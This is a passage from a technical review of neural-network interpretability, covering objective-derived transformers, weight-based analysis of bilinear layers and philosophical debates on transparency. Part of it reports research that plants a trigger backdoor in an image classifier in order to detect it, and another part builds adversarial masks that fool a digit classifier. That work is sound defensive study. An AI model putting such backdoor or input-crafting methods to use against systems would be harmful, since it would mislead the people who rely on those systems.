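Correcting the sign improved accuracy. Transposing the matrix improved it more, although the derivation gives no reason for it. A designer following the objective would therefore have chosen the second version, even though the last was the most accurate.

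The objective's value somewhat predicts how well a network generalises. Among CRATE models of the same width but different settings, those with a lower value averaged over the layers tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445, so the objective ordered about 72% of pairs correctly, slightly better than any other measure tested. Adding the objective to the training loss is a more direct test than this correlation, and it raised the standard model's accuracy only from 86.67% to 86.79%.

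#### Forcing the layers to descend

The mismatch also occurs in other unrolled transformers. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) observe that trained unrolled transformers generally do not improve steadily from layer to layer, and they give two reasons. First, training may choose weights that violate the conditions for descent, as with the tripled pattern above. Second, one optimisation problem is nested inside another, since the layers are supposed to minimise one quantity for given weights, while training chooses the weights to minimise a different quantity.

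Their remedy is to require every layer to reduce the expected loss by a set fraction. During training, a penalty on each layer grows as long as the layer violates this requirement. They applied this to a 24-layer version of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, on film reviews. Without the constraint, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and jumped at layer 19. With it, the loss fell smoothly from layer to layer. The constrained model also lost less accuracy when they added noise to its inputs.

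But the decrease is in the task loss, such as classification error, rather than in a coding rate or energy used to derive the architecture. The constraint makes a network behave like an optimiser, but it does not make the network's features compact or sparse.

### Several objectives for nearly the same layer

In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) justify the attention step in another way. They model each token as a signal in one subspace plus noise in the others, and drop the sparsifying step. In an idealised case, attention adds a copy of the signal, scaled by the step size, and leaves the noise unchanged, so a step size of 0.5 multiplies the signal by 1.5. After 12 layers, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 130 times its initial value. They prove that this ratio improves at a steady rate from layer to layer when the tokens come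 from their model.

This also changes how to interpret the finding of Hu and colleagues, because enlarging the signal raises the coding rate, so a step that fails as compression can succeed as denoising. However, the proof assumes that the right subspaces are already known, while a trained network has to find them. Wang and colleagues call their token model idealised and report performance close to that of GPT-2 and CRATE.

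In *PRISM*, Huang (2026) derives the usual attention step for a small language model, in which a layer adds the output of its heads, as a way to increase the coding rate of the signal. In CRATE, adding the output of attention was supposed to reduce a coding rate. PRISM also has a second group of heads that handles the noise, and the layer subtracts their output.

Huang reports that PRISM's signal heads came to follow long-range connections in a text and its noise heads local ones, and calls this spontaneous. But the design gives signal heads slow position codes and noise heads fast ones, so it favours this division from the start. The subspaces are learned through back-propagation. The derivation was also about signal and noise, which Huang reinterpreted as meaning and syntax to apply it to language. He calls the findings preliminary.

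The attention step can also be derived without a coding rate. *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps* (Ravuri and Lawrence, 2025) starts from a dimensionality reduction method that keeps similar data points close together. For a simplified, untrained transformer, this gives almost the standard attention step, except that each token is subtracted from its weighted average before the result is added to the token. The subtraction shrinks the old tokens, restoring a term that CRATE's derivation contains but its implementation omits. The change improved validation results on Shakespeare's text and on small ImageNet images.

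A layer's form therefore does not determine its objective. Someone who sees only the architecture could describe it as compressing, denoising or arranging similar tokens side by side, and would have to examine the trained weights to tell which description fits.

### Putting part of the objective into training

*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings the objective and the training loss closer together by moving the term that spreads out the features into the loss. It uses LeJEPA, a method that trains without labels and pushes features towards a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. The paper proves that this distribution also maximises the coding rate at a fixed total variance. The layers then follow from the two remaining terms, compression and sparsity, and keep the coefficient that shrinks the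 old tokens.

With a linear classifier on top, the network reached 88.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 31% fewer parameters than CRATE, which reached 89.18% when trained the same way. Training still sets the subspaces and adjusts the three coefficients that weight the parts of each update. These coefficients start at their derived values and must stay non-negative and add up to 1. The loss also contains a term, not derived from the coding-rate objective, that makes different crops of an image produce similar features.

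Bai and colleagues also removed all of the second step except a rectifier from ordinary ViTs, then trained the reduced networks to imitate the originals. The reduced networks had about 66% fewer parameters and kept competitive accuracy. An attention-only network can evidently work well without a white-box derivation, so its accuracy is weak evidence for such a derivation.

### Do the heads find meaningful parts?

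Yu and colleagues show four attention heads that seem to respond to the legs, body, face and ears of animals. They picked these heads by hand using one image, then displayed the same heads on other images. The pictures suggest that the heads are consistent, but Yu and colleagues don't measure how often each head responds to its part or describe the heads they didn't select.

They did measure how well the features separate objects from the background. In this experiment they swapped the two derived steps for their ordinary counterparts one at a time:

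| Attention | Second step | ImageNet accuracy | Coarse segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Derived | 74.2% | 23.9 |
| Derived | Ordinary | 79.2% | 22.0 |
| Ordinary | Derived | 77.8% | 18.4 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80.9% | 14.1 |

This is good evidence that the derived attention step makes objects easier to find, because the rest of the network stays the same. The attention step accounts for most of the difference in segmentation, and it lowers accuracy by less than two points when the second step is ordinary. The cause may be that each head uses one matrix instead of three, regardless of the objective the step was derived from.

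The derivation is not necessary for the effect either. In a harder test, which scores automatically detected objects from 0 to 100, CRATE-Base got 1.3 and ViT-Base 0.4 when both learned from labels. When both learned without labels, using the DINO method, ViT-Base got 2.5 and CRATE-Base 1.6. The objective also has no term for legs or ears, so someone still has to examine the trained network to discover whether a head responds to them.

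### Is a known objective an explanation?

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, gives the fullest defence of the approach. It presents convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers as unrolled algorithms that compress data step by step, and contrasts this deductive method with designing networks by trial and error. Three of its four authors also worked on CRATE, and the fourth worked on the attention-only design, so the book is not an independent assessment of the programme.

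Deriving a network from a stated objective gives each layer a purpose and indicates what to measure inside the network. The objective also suggests simplifications. CRATE-Base, for example, has 22.8 million parameters, while a ViT with the same depth and width has 86.5 million. Hu and colleagues could show that an attention step did the opposite of what was intended only because its purpose had been stated.

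The objective is the same for every network in the family. A CRATE network that classifies animals shares it with one that classifies chest X-rays, so the objective cannot explain why the first network calls a picture a cat. Zhang and colleagues would call this interpretation generic. The derivation does not specify the trained subspaces, dictionaries and output matrices, which contain what the network has learned about cats. ReduNet's derivation explains more because its formula links every weight to the training data, but the formula does not give the meaning of the directions that those weights stretch or shrink.

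Similarly, the untrained networks that Hu and colleagues measured lowered the objective over most of their layers before they had learned to recognise anything.

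## Can a trained layer be read from its weights alone?

The weights of a bilinear layer come from training, as they do in the networks derived from an objective, but anyone can multiply them out and read the layer without running it.

### Why an ordinary non-linearity gets in the way

The rectified unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) returns 2 for the input (3, 1), and raising x₁ by 1 raises the result by 1. For the input (1, 3) it returns 0, and raising x₁ by 1 changes nothing. The weights are 1 and −1 in both cases, so we also need to know x₂ to determine the effect of x₁. A layer of 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear formula. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) points out that other non-linearities typically create interactions of all orders between the inputs.

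A bilinear unit computes (w·x)(v·x), the product of two linear functions of the input, and a bilinear layer's outputs are weighted sums of such units. Many language models use a similar unit, the gated linear unit (usually the version called SwiGLU), which passes one of the two factors through a non-linearity before multiplying. Without that non-linearity, the unit is bilinear. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to read bilinear layers from their weights and tests it on images and text.

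### One matrix for each output direction

The method starts from an output direction, which is a weighted combination of the layer's outputs, such as the one that gives the score for the digit 3. If this combination gives unit a the total weight cₐ, its value is

Σₐ cₐ (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with qᵢⱼ = Σₐ cₐ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ.

The number qᵢⱼ is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the value depends only on the sum qᵢⱼ + qⱼᵢ, and we can replace both numbers with their average. This gives a symmetric matrix Q, and the value is xᵀQx.

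For (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), the initial matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Averaging it with its transpose gives Q, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which represents x₁² − x₂². A layer that computes x₁·x₁ and x₂·x₂ in two units and subtracts the second from the first has different weights but the same Q.

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches or flips. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue. With eigenvectors eᵢ of length 1 and eigenvalues λᵢ,

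xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)².

Each term is a fixed number times the square of a score for how well the input matches only one pattern.

The simplest case is the product x₁x₂. Its matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so the sum direction has eigenvalue ½. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so the difference direction has eigenvalue −½. Scaling both directions to length 1 gives

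x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

For the input (3, 2) this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, and for (3, −2) it is 0.25 − 6.25 = −6. A product therefore measures how much more strongly the inputs agree than differ.

Adding a constant input of 1 lets the same scheme cover layers with offsets. For example, the product (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2) contains linear terms and a constant as well as x₁x₂.

### Strokes in a digit classifier

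Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Each network has a linear step, one bilinear layer and a linear classifier. The classifier's weights for each class give the output directions, and the first linear step makes it possible to display the eigenvectors as images.

For most digits, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue looks like a typical stroke or the whole digit. For the digit 5, the top two match its horizontal upper stroke at different heights, and the next two match its lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly match features of other digits, such as an upward curve where a 5 has its flat top. For images of clothing, the eigenvectors look like local edge detectors for features such as the gap between trouser legs.

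Because the match is squared, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 that combines two shapes, a 1 with one slant in its positive part and a 1 with a different slant in its negative part. The top eigenvector for the same digit responded most strongly to three images of the digit 4. Another eigenvector, with a negative eigenvalue, responds to horizontal lines in the middle and probably cancels this mistake. Looking only at the top eigenvector would therefore give the wrong idea of what the network recognises as a 1.

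Only a few eigenvectors matter much for accuracy. In a layer with 300 dimensions, keeping 10 per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. These eigenvectors are also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top one (1 means identical directions). Individual neurons usually differ between runs, but Q does not depend on how the computation is divided among them.

#### Readable weights need suitable training

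Without regularisation, the eigenvectors were noisy and had large values near the border of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise during training removed these artefacts and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Also adding weight decay made the eigenvectors cleaner still but returned accuracy to its original level. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and both be decomposed exactly, even though only one gives recognisable patterns.

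The effect on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write that stronger noise reduces it, but their measurements show that noise increases it and weight decay reduces it.

#### A known rule and an attack

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network has to answer "true" if an image resembles either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. Earlier researchers had worked out the rule for an ordinary network, but they needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the target image. This test is unusually favourable to the method, because squaring an image's match with the eigenvector gives the same result for the image and its negative.

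The weights also suffice to construct inputs that fool the classifier. Adding an eigenvector to an image would activate other eigenvectors that overlap with it, so Pearce and colleagues computed a mask that matches one eigenvector and is perpendicular to the others in a chosen set. If the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the mask for the first is (1, −0.75). (Eigenvectors of one digit never overlap, but those of different digits can.)

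Masks for the digit 3 do not look like a 3, but they lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they made the network mistake other digits for a 3. In the network trained without noise, a mask confined to border pixels also worked, which confirms that the artefacts at the border affected decisions.

### In language models, data return

A digit classifier's ten outputs have known names, but a middle layer of a language model has hundreds of unnamed outputs, so someone must first choose which directions to analyze. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

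Their first language model had six layers and about 33 million parameters, and was trained on simple children's stories. One dictionary feature activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. The largest entries of its matrix pair negation features with features that favour negative words such as "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output depends on both together. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are close to the equal and opposite pair that a product of two inputs would produce. An approximation using only these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity, and 0.76 when the feature was active.

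Pearce and colleagues hand-picked this example, but they also measured many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. For most features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the actual activation on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. This error comes from keeping only two eigenvectors, since the full set reproduces the layer exactly.

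The result depends heavily on the dictionary. For one layer, the researchers trained five autoencoders for different lengths of time. Between the shortest and longest training runs, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change. The computation they seem to perform therefore depends on directions fitted to activations from a particular collection of text.

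A singular value decomposition of the matrices for all outputs together also ranks the output directions using the weights alone. In the digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The less important directions were harder to describe.

### Every layer doubles the degree

A bilinear layer returns products of two inputs. A second layer multiplies those products together, which gives products of four inputs, and L layers give products of up to 2^L. More generally, if each layer raises its linear combinations to the power r, the degree after l layers is r^l, as *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) states. (The terms in the expansion of second-order scattering coefficients multiplied in a similar way.)

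Here is the growth for a network with 256 numbers per layer and two 256 × 256 weight matrices in each:

| Bilinear layers | Stored weights | Degree | Coefficients of that degree, per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131,072 | 2 | 32,896 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 4 | 183 million |
| 3 | 393,216 | 8 | 510 trillion |

The complete formula still exists, but nobody could write it out, let alone read it.

One alternative is to work backwards from the last layer. Each of its eigenvectors serves as an output direction for the layer below, which has its own eigenvectors for that direction. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a two-layer digit classifier. Each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the upper layer, so only a few branches mattered. For the digit 6, the branch that raised the score contained sharp lines specific to a 6, and the branch that lowered it contained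 vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suggest that this helps the network reject digits that only resemble a 6. But with 300 dimensions, two layers give up to 90,000 lower eigenvectors per digit, and three give up to 27 million. The researchers consider the method unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models.

#### Decomposing the whole stack

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids the tree. It first changes the coordinates between layers so that all the scaling ends up in the final step. Then, working down from the output, it keeps only the combinations of each layer's numbers that the layers above use most. Computing time is proportional to depth and to the fourth power of width, so doubling the width takes 16 times as long.

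They tested it on a three-layer network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The connections between layers needed only 2 to 13 effective dimensions, whereas decomposing each layer separately gave 83 to 229, so analysing layers one at a time had hidden this simplicity. This fits a warning by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, that layer boundaries need not match meaningful units of computation.

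The network was simple partly because it made little use of its depth. In the first two layers, interactions with the constant input made up about 90% of the weights' size, so these layers were almost linear. That let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors straight back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. The accuracies also suggest that one multiplication does most of the work:

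| Layers | Bilinear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A purely linear model reached 23%. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret.

#### Comparing networks exactly

Some questions have exact answers even when the polynomial is too large to write out. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, measure how similar two networks f and g are by

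E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E‖f(x)‖² · E‖g(x)‖²),

where E is the average over all inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. For polynomial networks, an algorithm computes this number from the weights, layer by layer, without any sample inputs. The result is 1 only if one network computes a positive multiple of the other. A unit that computes x₁x₂ directly and a pair of units that compute it from the sum and the difference have similarity 1, although their weights look nothing alike.

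In one test, the researchers planted a backdoor in a one-layer classifier of house numbers by teaching it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The trick worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. They then compared versions of the network saved before and after. The scores below are the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between the periods, so a higher score means a clearer break:

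| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| New measure, whole network | 0.24 |
| New measure, output for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Computing the last row requires knowing the trigger. The new measure located the change in the right output without that knowledge, but it needs an earlier version of the network for comparison and does not reveal the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for detecting a change than for finding the parts that cause it. The measure also uses Gaussian inputs, which look like static, so it can register differences that never matter for photographs.

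They also tracked the training of a two-layer language model whose attention uses only multiplication. Each attention layer has degree 5 because it multiplies two comparisons between tokens, each of degree 2, by the token it passes on, so two layers reach degree 25. The measure separated phases of training that other measures did not distinguish, but this is far from a readable account of the model.

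### What the restriction costs

In the six-layer story model, Pearce and colleagues measured a prediction loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same (1.337 and 1.336).

Making attention polynomial hurts performance more than using bilinear layers does. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models with about 500 million parameters. Bilinear layers did about as well as SwiGLU, but the model that also replaced attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, even with 10% more parameters. Smaller models did much worse, possibly because Riggs used settings that others had tuned for ordinary attention at that size. He estimates that the new attention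 is between 15% worse and 10% better. The models also kept a normalisation step inside attention that is not polynomial, so exact analysis would not cover the whole of each model.

According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed models use gated layers, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had partly avoided this by taking TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removing the non-linearity from its gates during further training. After 400 million tokens of this training, compared with 3 trillion in the original, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change.

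#### Approximating ordinary layers

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and compute the quadratic function closest to it. Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for this in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variation in the outputs. They had to refine it on artificial samples that imitate the digits, because the exact calculation for such inputs was too large. Degree two is the practical limit, since a cubic function of 10,000 inputs would need 10¹² coefficients per output.

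Language models are harder to read from their weights. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) examined all 36 feed-forward layers (the layers between attention steps) of three small models. The best linear approximation explained between 22% and 99.6% of a layer's output. Adding a bilinear term with 16 products typically explained less than one additional percentage point, and at most 13. This was also true of the model with gated layers, even though those layers multiply two functions of the input. A quadratic with more products might do better, but 16 are evidently not enough.

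In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied quadratics to a model's activations instead of its layers. They fitted dictionaries of quadratic features to activations of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model. One feature responds to years, and another separates "for example" from other uses of "for". A feature's coefficients alone determine the shape of the region where it responds. Autoencoders with different constraints recovered the same overall subspace but learned different dictionaries, so the exact geometry is a property of the fitted dictionary, not of the language model's weights.

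## Why can a complete formula fall short of an explanation?

The formula for three stacked bilinear layers is exact, but it has trillions of coefficients per output, too many for anyone to read. A complete formula can also fail to explain anything for reasons other than size, some of which apply even to a formula that fits on one line.

### Too many terms to follow

Cotter and Kingsbury's scattering network describes a small colour image with 3,888 numbers. To score one class by hand with a linear classifier, a person would multiply each number by its weight and add up the products. Every step is simple arithmetic, but at ten seconds per number, scoring one class would take almost 11 hours, and scoring 1,000 classes would take 450 days without a break.

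Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that programs are hard to follow because of their size rather than their speed. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had described computer models as opaque when they run too fast for people to follow, but Creel points out that a program can print its steps for someone to read later. Reading the printout of a large program could take longer than a lifetime, and even a reader who finished it might not know how the steps work together or how much each contributes to the result. Following the calculation for one input also gives little insight into how the program handles other inputs. A program that stops immediately with an error message on one input is easy to follow in that case, but may still be opaque as a whole.

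A short statement can still cover a long calculation. The theorem that adding noise to an input changes its scattering features by no more than the size of the noise holds whether there are 3,888 features or 3 million, and its proof doesn't list them. A short summary can also cover the activity of one particular network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Once we know the six directions, six numbers describe the state of all 5,000 neurons.

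But we can answer only some questions with each summary. We cannot use the noise theorem to explain why a classifier labelled a photograph as a cat, or work out from the six numbers what the activity is for. This problem affects every large model. Fixed filters help a little because we can prove theorems about them before anyone trains a classifier, but the classifier may still have thousands of weights.

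### From pixels to the world

A feature's formula relates the feature to pixels or sound samples, but the people using it usually want to know about an animal, an ocean current or a disease. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that what we can learn about the world from a model depends mainly on the evidence connecting the model to the world. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

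One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is easy to follow. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This shows that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods, but not that they did so in any real city. Researchers tested that only many years later and found limited support for it.

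Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One detects melanoma in photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is evidence of cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Another predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspect that this is because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
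- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responds to grooming and to the style of the photographs, which have nothing to do with that theory.

All three cases are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that the link accounts for the differences in what we can learn from them.

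One objection is that checking the link often requires looking inside the model. Sullivan mentions a classifier that used the snowy background to tell wolves from dogs, a fault that people can discover by mapping which parts of an image affect the network's output. She accepts that we need to know roughly which features a model relies on, and in later work she says that these high-level features matter more than the model's inner details. Scattering coefficients are useful here because each comes from a known operation and can be compared with other measurements. Skinner and colleagues made such a comparison when they filtered the fast waves out of their ocean simulation to check what they had inferred from the sparsity ratio.

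In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) questions the comparison with toy models such as Schelling's. Jensen treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe observed patterns without deriving them from an underlying mechanism.

Every model, including a checkerboard, requires evidence about the world. This argument concerns understanding the world, and Sullivan agrees that hidden details can prevent us from understanding the model itself. An engineer who asks why a scattering classifier confuses bells with funnels is asking about the classifier, and the formula for the filters answers that question.

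### Algorithm, code and run

A formula also describes a program at only one level. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

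The formula for a scattering network provides only functional transparency, and the code can depart from it in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a designer wants a feature that responds only to rises in a signal, and uses the filter (1, −1) followed by a rectifier. For a step from 2 to 6, the convolution formula gives 6 − 2 = 4. Most deep-learning software doesn't reverse the filter as the formula requires, so it computes 2 − 6 = −4, which the rectifier turns into 0. The program then detects falls instead of rises. With a modulus in place of the rectifier, both versions give 4, so the discrepancy would go unnoticed.

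Established scientific software contains errors too. Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors previously unknown to the field.

Even correct code can give misleading results in a particular run. A wavelet that repeats every 80 samples matches a 100 Hz tone if the recording has 8,000 samples per second. If the recording has 16,000 samples per second, the same wavelet matches 200 Hz, and path labels that assume the lower rate give every frequency wrong by a factor of two. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the stored data.

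Some purposes do not require all three kinds of transparency. Sullivan points out that two programs can calculate a factorial in different ways, and that a climate scientist using the result does not need to know which method the computer used. Creel likewise accepts that one kind can be enough for a given goal.

These gaps can occur in any software, but they are easier to find in a prescribed extractor because its formula specifies the correct output. An engineer can feed in a tremolo, calculate its coefficients separately and compare them with the extractor's output. A hidden feature of a trained network has no such specification. Creel notes that we usually don't know the algorithm a deep network has learned, even though we know the one used to train it.

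### Is there a short description to find?

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network has a short description. They argue that the understandable part of a network is its recipe, meaning the architecture, objective, learning rule and optimisation method, which fit into a few equations. The recipe is also more useful, because someone who knows it can build a network for a new task, whereas the trained weights are of little use beyond the original task.

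One objection from physics is that temperature and pressure are enough to predict much of a gas's behaviour, even though nobody can list the states of all its atoms. One reply is that atoms are identical and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces that go back to birth. On this view, a short description of the brain might still predict something limited, such as eye movements, but it could not perform a task that depends on many unrelated facts about the world.

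The rainbow experiments described earlier partly undermine this answer, at least for artificial networks. Replacing every hidden weight with a random draw from a fitted distribution lowered a learned scattering network's accuracy by only a few points. Describing the network by this distribution is similar to describing a gas by its temperature. But the description still needs a large covariance matrix for each layer, and its simplest version does not fit ordinary ImageNet networks.

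Another reply draws on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later in training suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that measures of the network's complexity, such as the length of its shortest description, typically fall during this change. A compact rule seems to replace the memorised examples. But the standard examples of grokking are tasks that have a short rule to begin with, such as modular addition. Lillicrap and Kording expect short descriptions where the world is simple, and doubt them for tasks such as recognising photographs. The disagreement is therefore about how much of recognising a photograph depends on general rules and how much on separate facts about balloons, clowns and everything else.

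In a transparent extractor, how well a complete formula works as an explanation depends on which part it describes. Fixed filters have a short description by design. The trained mixing matrices and classifiers contain the learned information about particular objects, so a complete formula can fall short of explaining them, as it can for any other trained network.

### Who finds the right feature?

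Even when a short description exists, someone has to find it. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub, 2026) tested whether standard learning methods could find one for a problem that mathematicians already understand. A quintic polynomial has x⁵ as its highest power, and apart from borderline cases its graph crosses the x-axis at one, three or five points, which are its real roots. No general formula using arithmetic and radicals gives the roots, but classical methods can count the real ones.

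The researchers generated 40,000 quintics with coefficients between −10 and 10 and computed the roots numerically. They then trained models to predict the number of real roots from the coefficients, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The main comparison was between neural networks and decision trees, which make their predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions that people can read. These are the average accuracies over the three classes, for which guessing would give 33%:

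| Model | Coefficients only | With one added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.3% | 89.9% |
| Decision tree | 59.9% | 84.2% |

The added feature, which the researchers designed, looks at the polynomial's values at its turning points and counts how often the sign changes from one to the next. Between two neighbouring turning points the graph only rises or only falls, so each change of sign means exactly one crossing. Here are four examples:

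| Polynomial | Values at the turning points | Sign changes | Real roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x | 3.6, −1.4, 1.4, −3.6 | 3 | 5 |
| x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x + 2 | 5.6, 0.6, 3.4, −1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x + 4 | 7.6, 2.6, 5.4, 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| x⁵ − 5x³ + 6x + 1 | 1.4, −1.7, 3.7, 0.6 | 2 | 3 |

The rule that the researchers read from their best tree predicts one root for no sign changes, three for one change and five for two or more. It is right for the first three polynomials but wrong for the last, because it ignores crossings outside the outermost turning points. This omission probably accounts for some of the tree's remaining errors. A readable rule can therefore be wrong, although the error is easy to find on paper because the rule is explicit.

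A correct rule has a clear advantage over an approximation. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested neural networks and trees on fourth-degree polynomials with coefficients up to ten times larger than those in training. The networks' accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%, while trees given the exact algebraic features stayed at 100%. Those trees also needed only 50 to 100 examples, while the networks needed thousands. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned an approximation tied to the training data.

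Some of the results for quintics are hard to explain. One set of added features came from Sturm's method, which gives the exact number of real roots as the difference between two counts. A tree with those counts should have been almost perfect, but it reached only 62.1%. With all 63 added features, including the successful one, the tree reached 68.2%, well below its score with far fewer features. The features or the tree settings may have been faulty, so the low scores are weak evidence about what trees can discover.

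Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network, and the tree relied almost entirely on the count of sign changes. But the network had been given that count as an input, so we cannot tell from this result what a network learns from the coefficients alone. They did not test transformers trained on mathematics or systems that write programs, and they leave open whether other methods could find the rule unaided.

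Of all the arguments, this one applies most directly to extractors with prescribed filters, because their designers must know which features matter before training starts. Wavelets and averaging work well on handwritten digits because people knew that small shifts and warps rarely turn one digit into another. Nobody had comparable knowledge of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the trained parts had to learn the rest. But designers have to find a correct feature only once, and it then works on inputs far from any training data.

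### What people do with a visible model

Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that transparency can refer either to a property of a system or to the situation of the person trying to know something about it. A formula guarantees only the first, so it has to be tested with people to find out whether it helps them.

In the apartment-price experiments described at the beginning, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that being able to predict a model did not lead to better decisions. The visible two-input model was the easiest to predict, but people followed it no more closely than a hidden model with eight inputs, even though following it would have made their own estimates more accurate.

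Visible coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model's errors on unusual apartments in three of the four experiments. The effect did not appear in the experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The clearest cases were apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the New York model overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distract people from the apartment, which would explain why a warning about the layout helped.

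Later experiments have tested related questions with other tasks. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that priced Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate. Each explanation was a bar chart of the importance of up to 19 inputs. The number of inputs had no detectable effect on people's choices, so the advantage of small models in the apartment study did not carry over to this task. The share of correct choices depended on where the charts came from:

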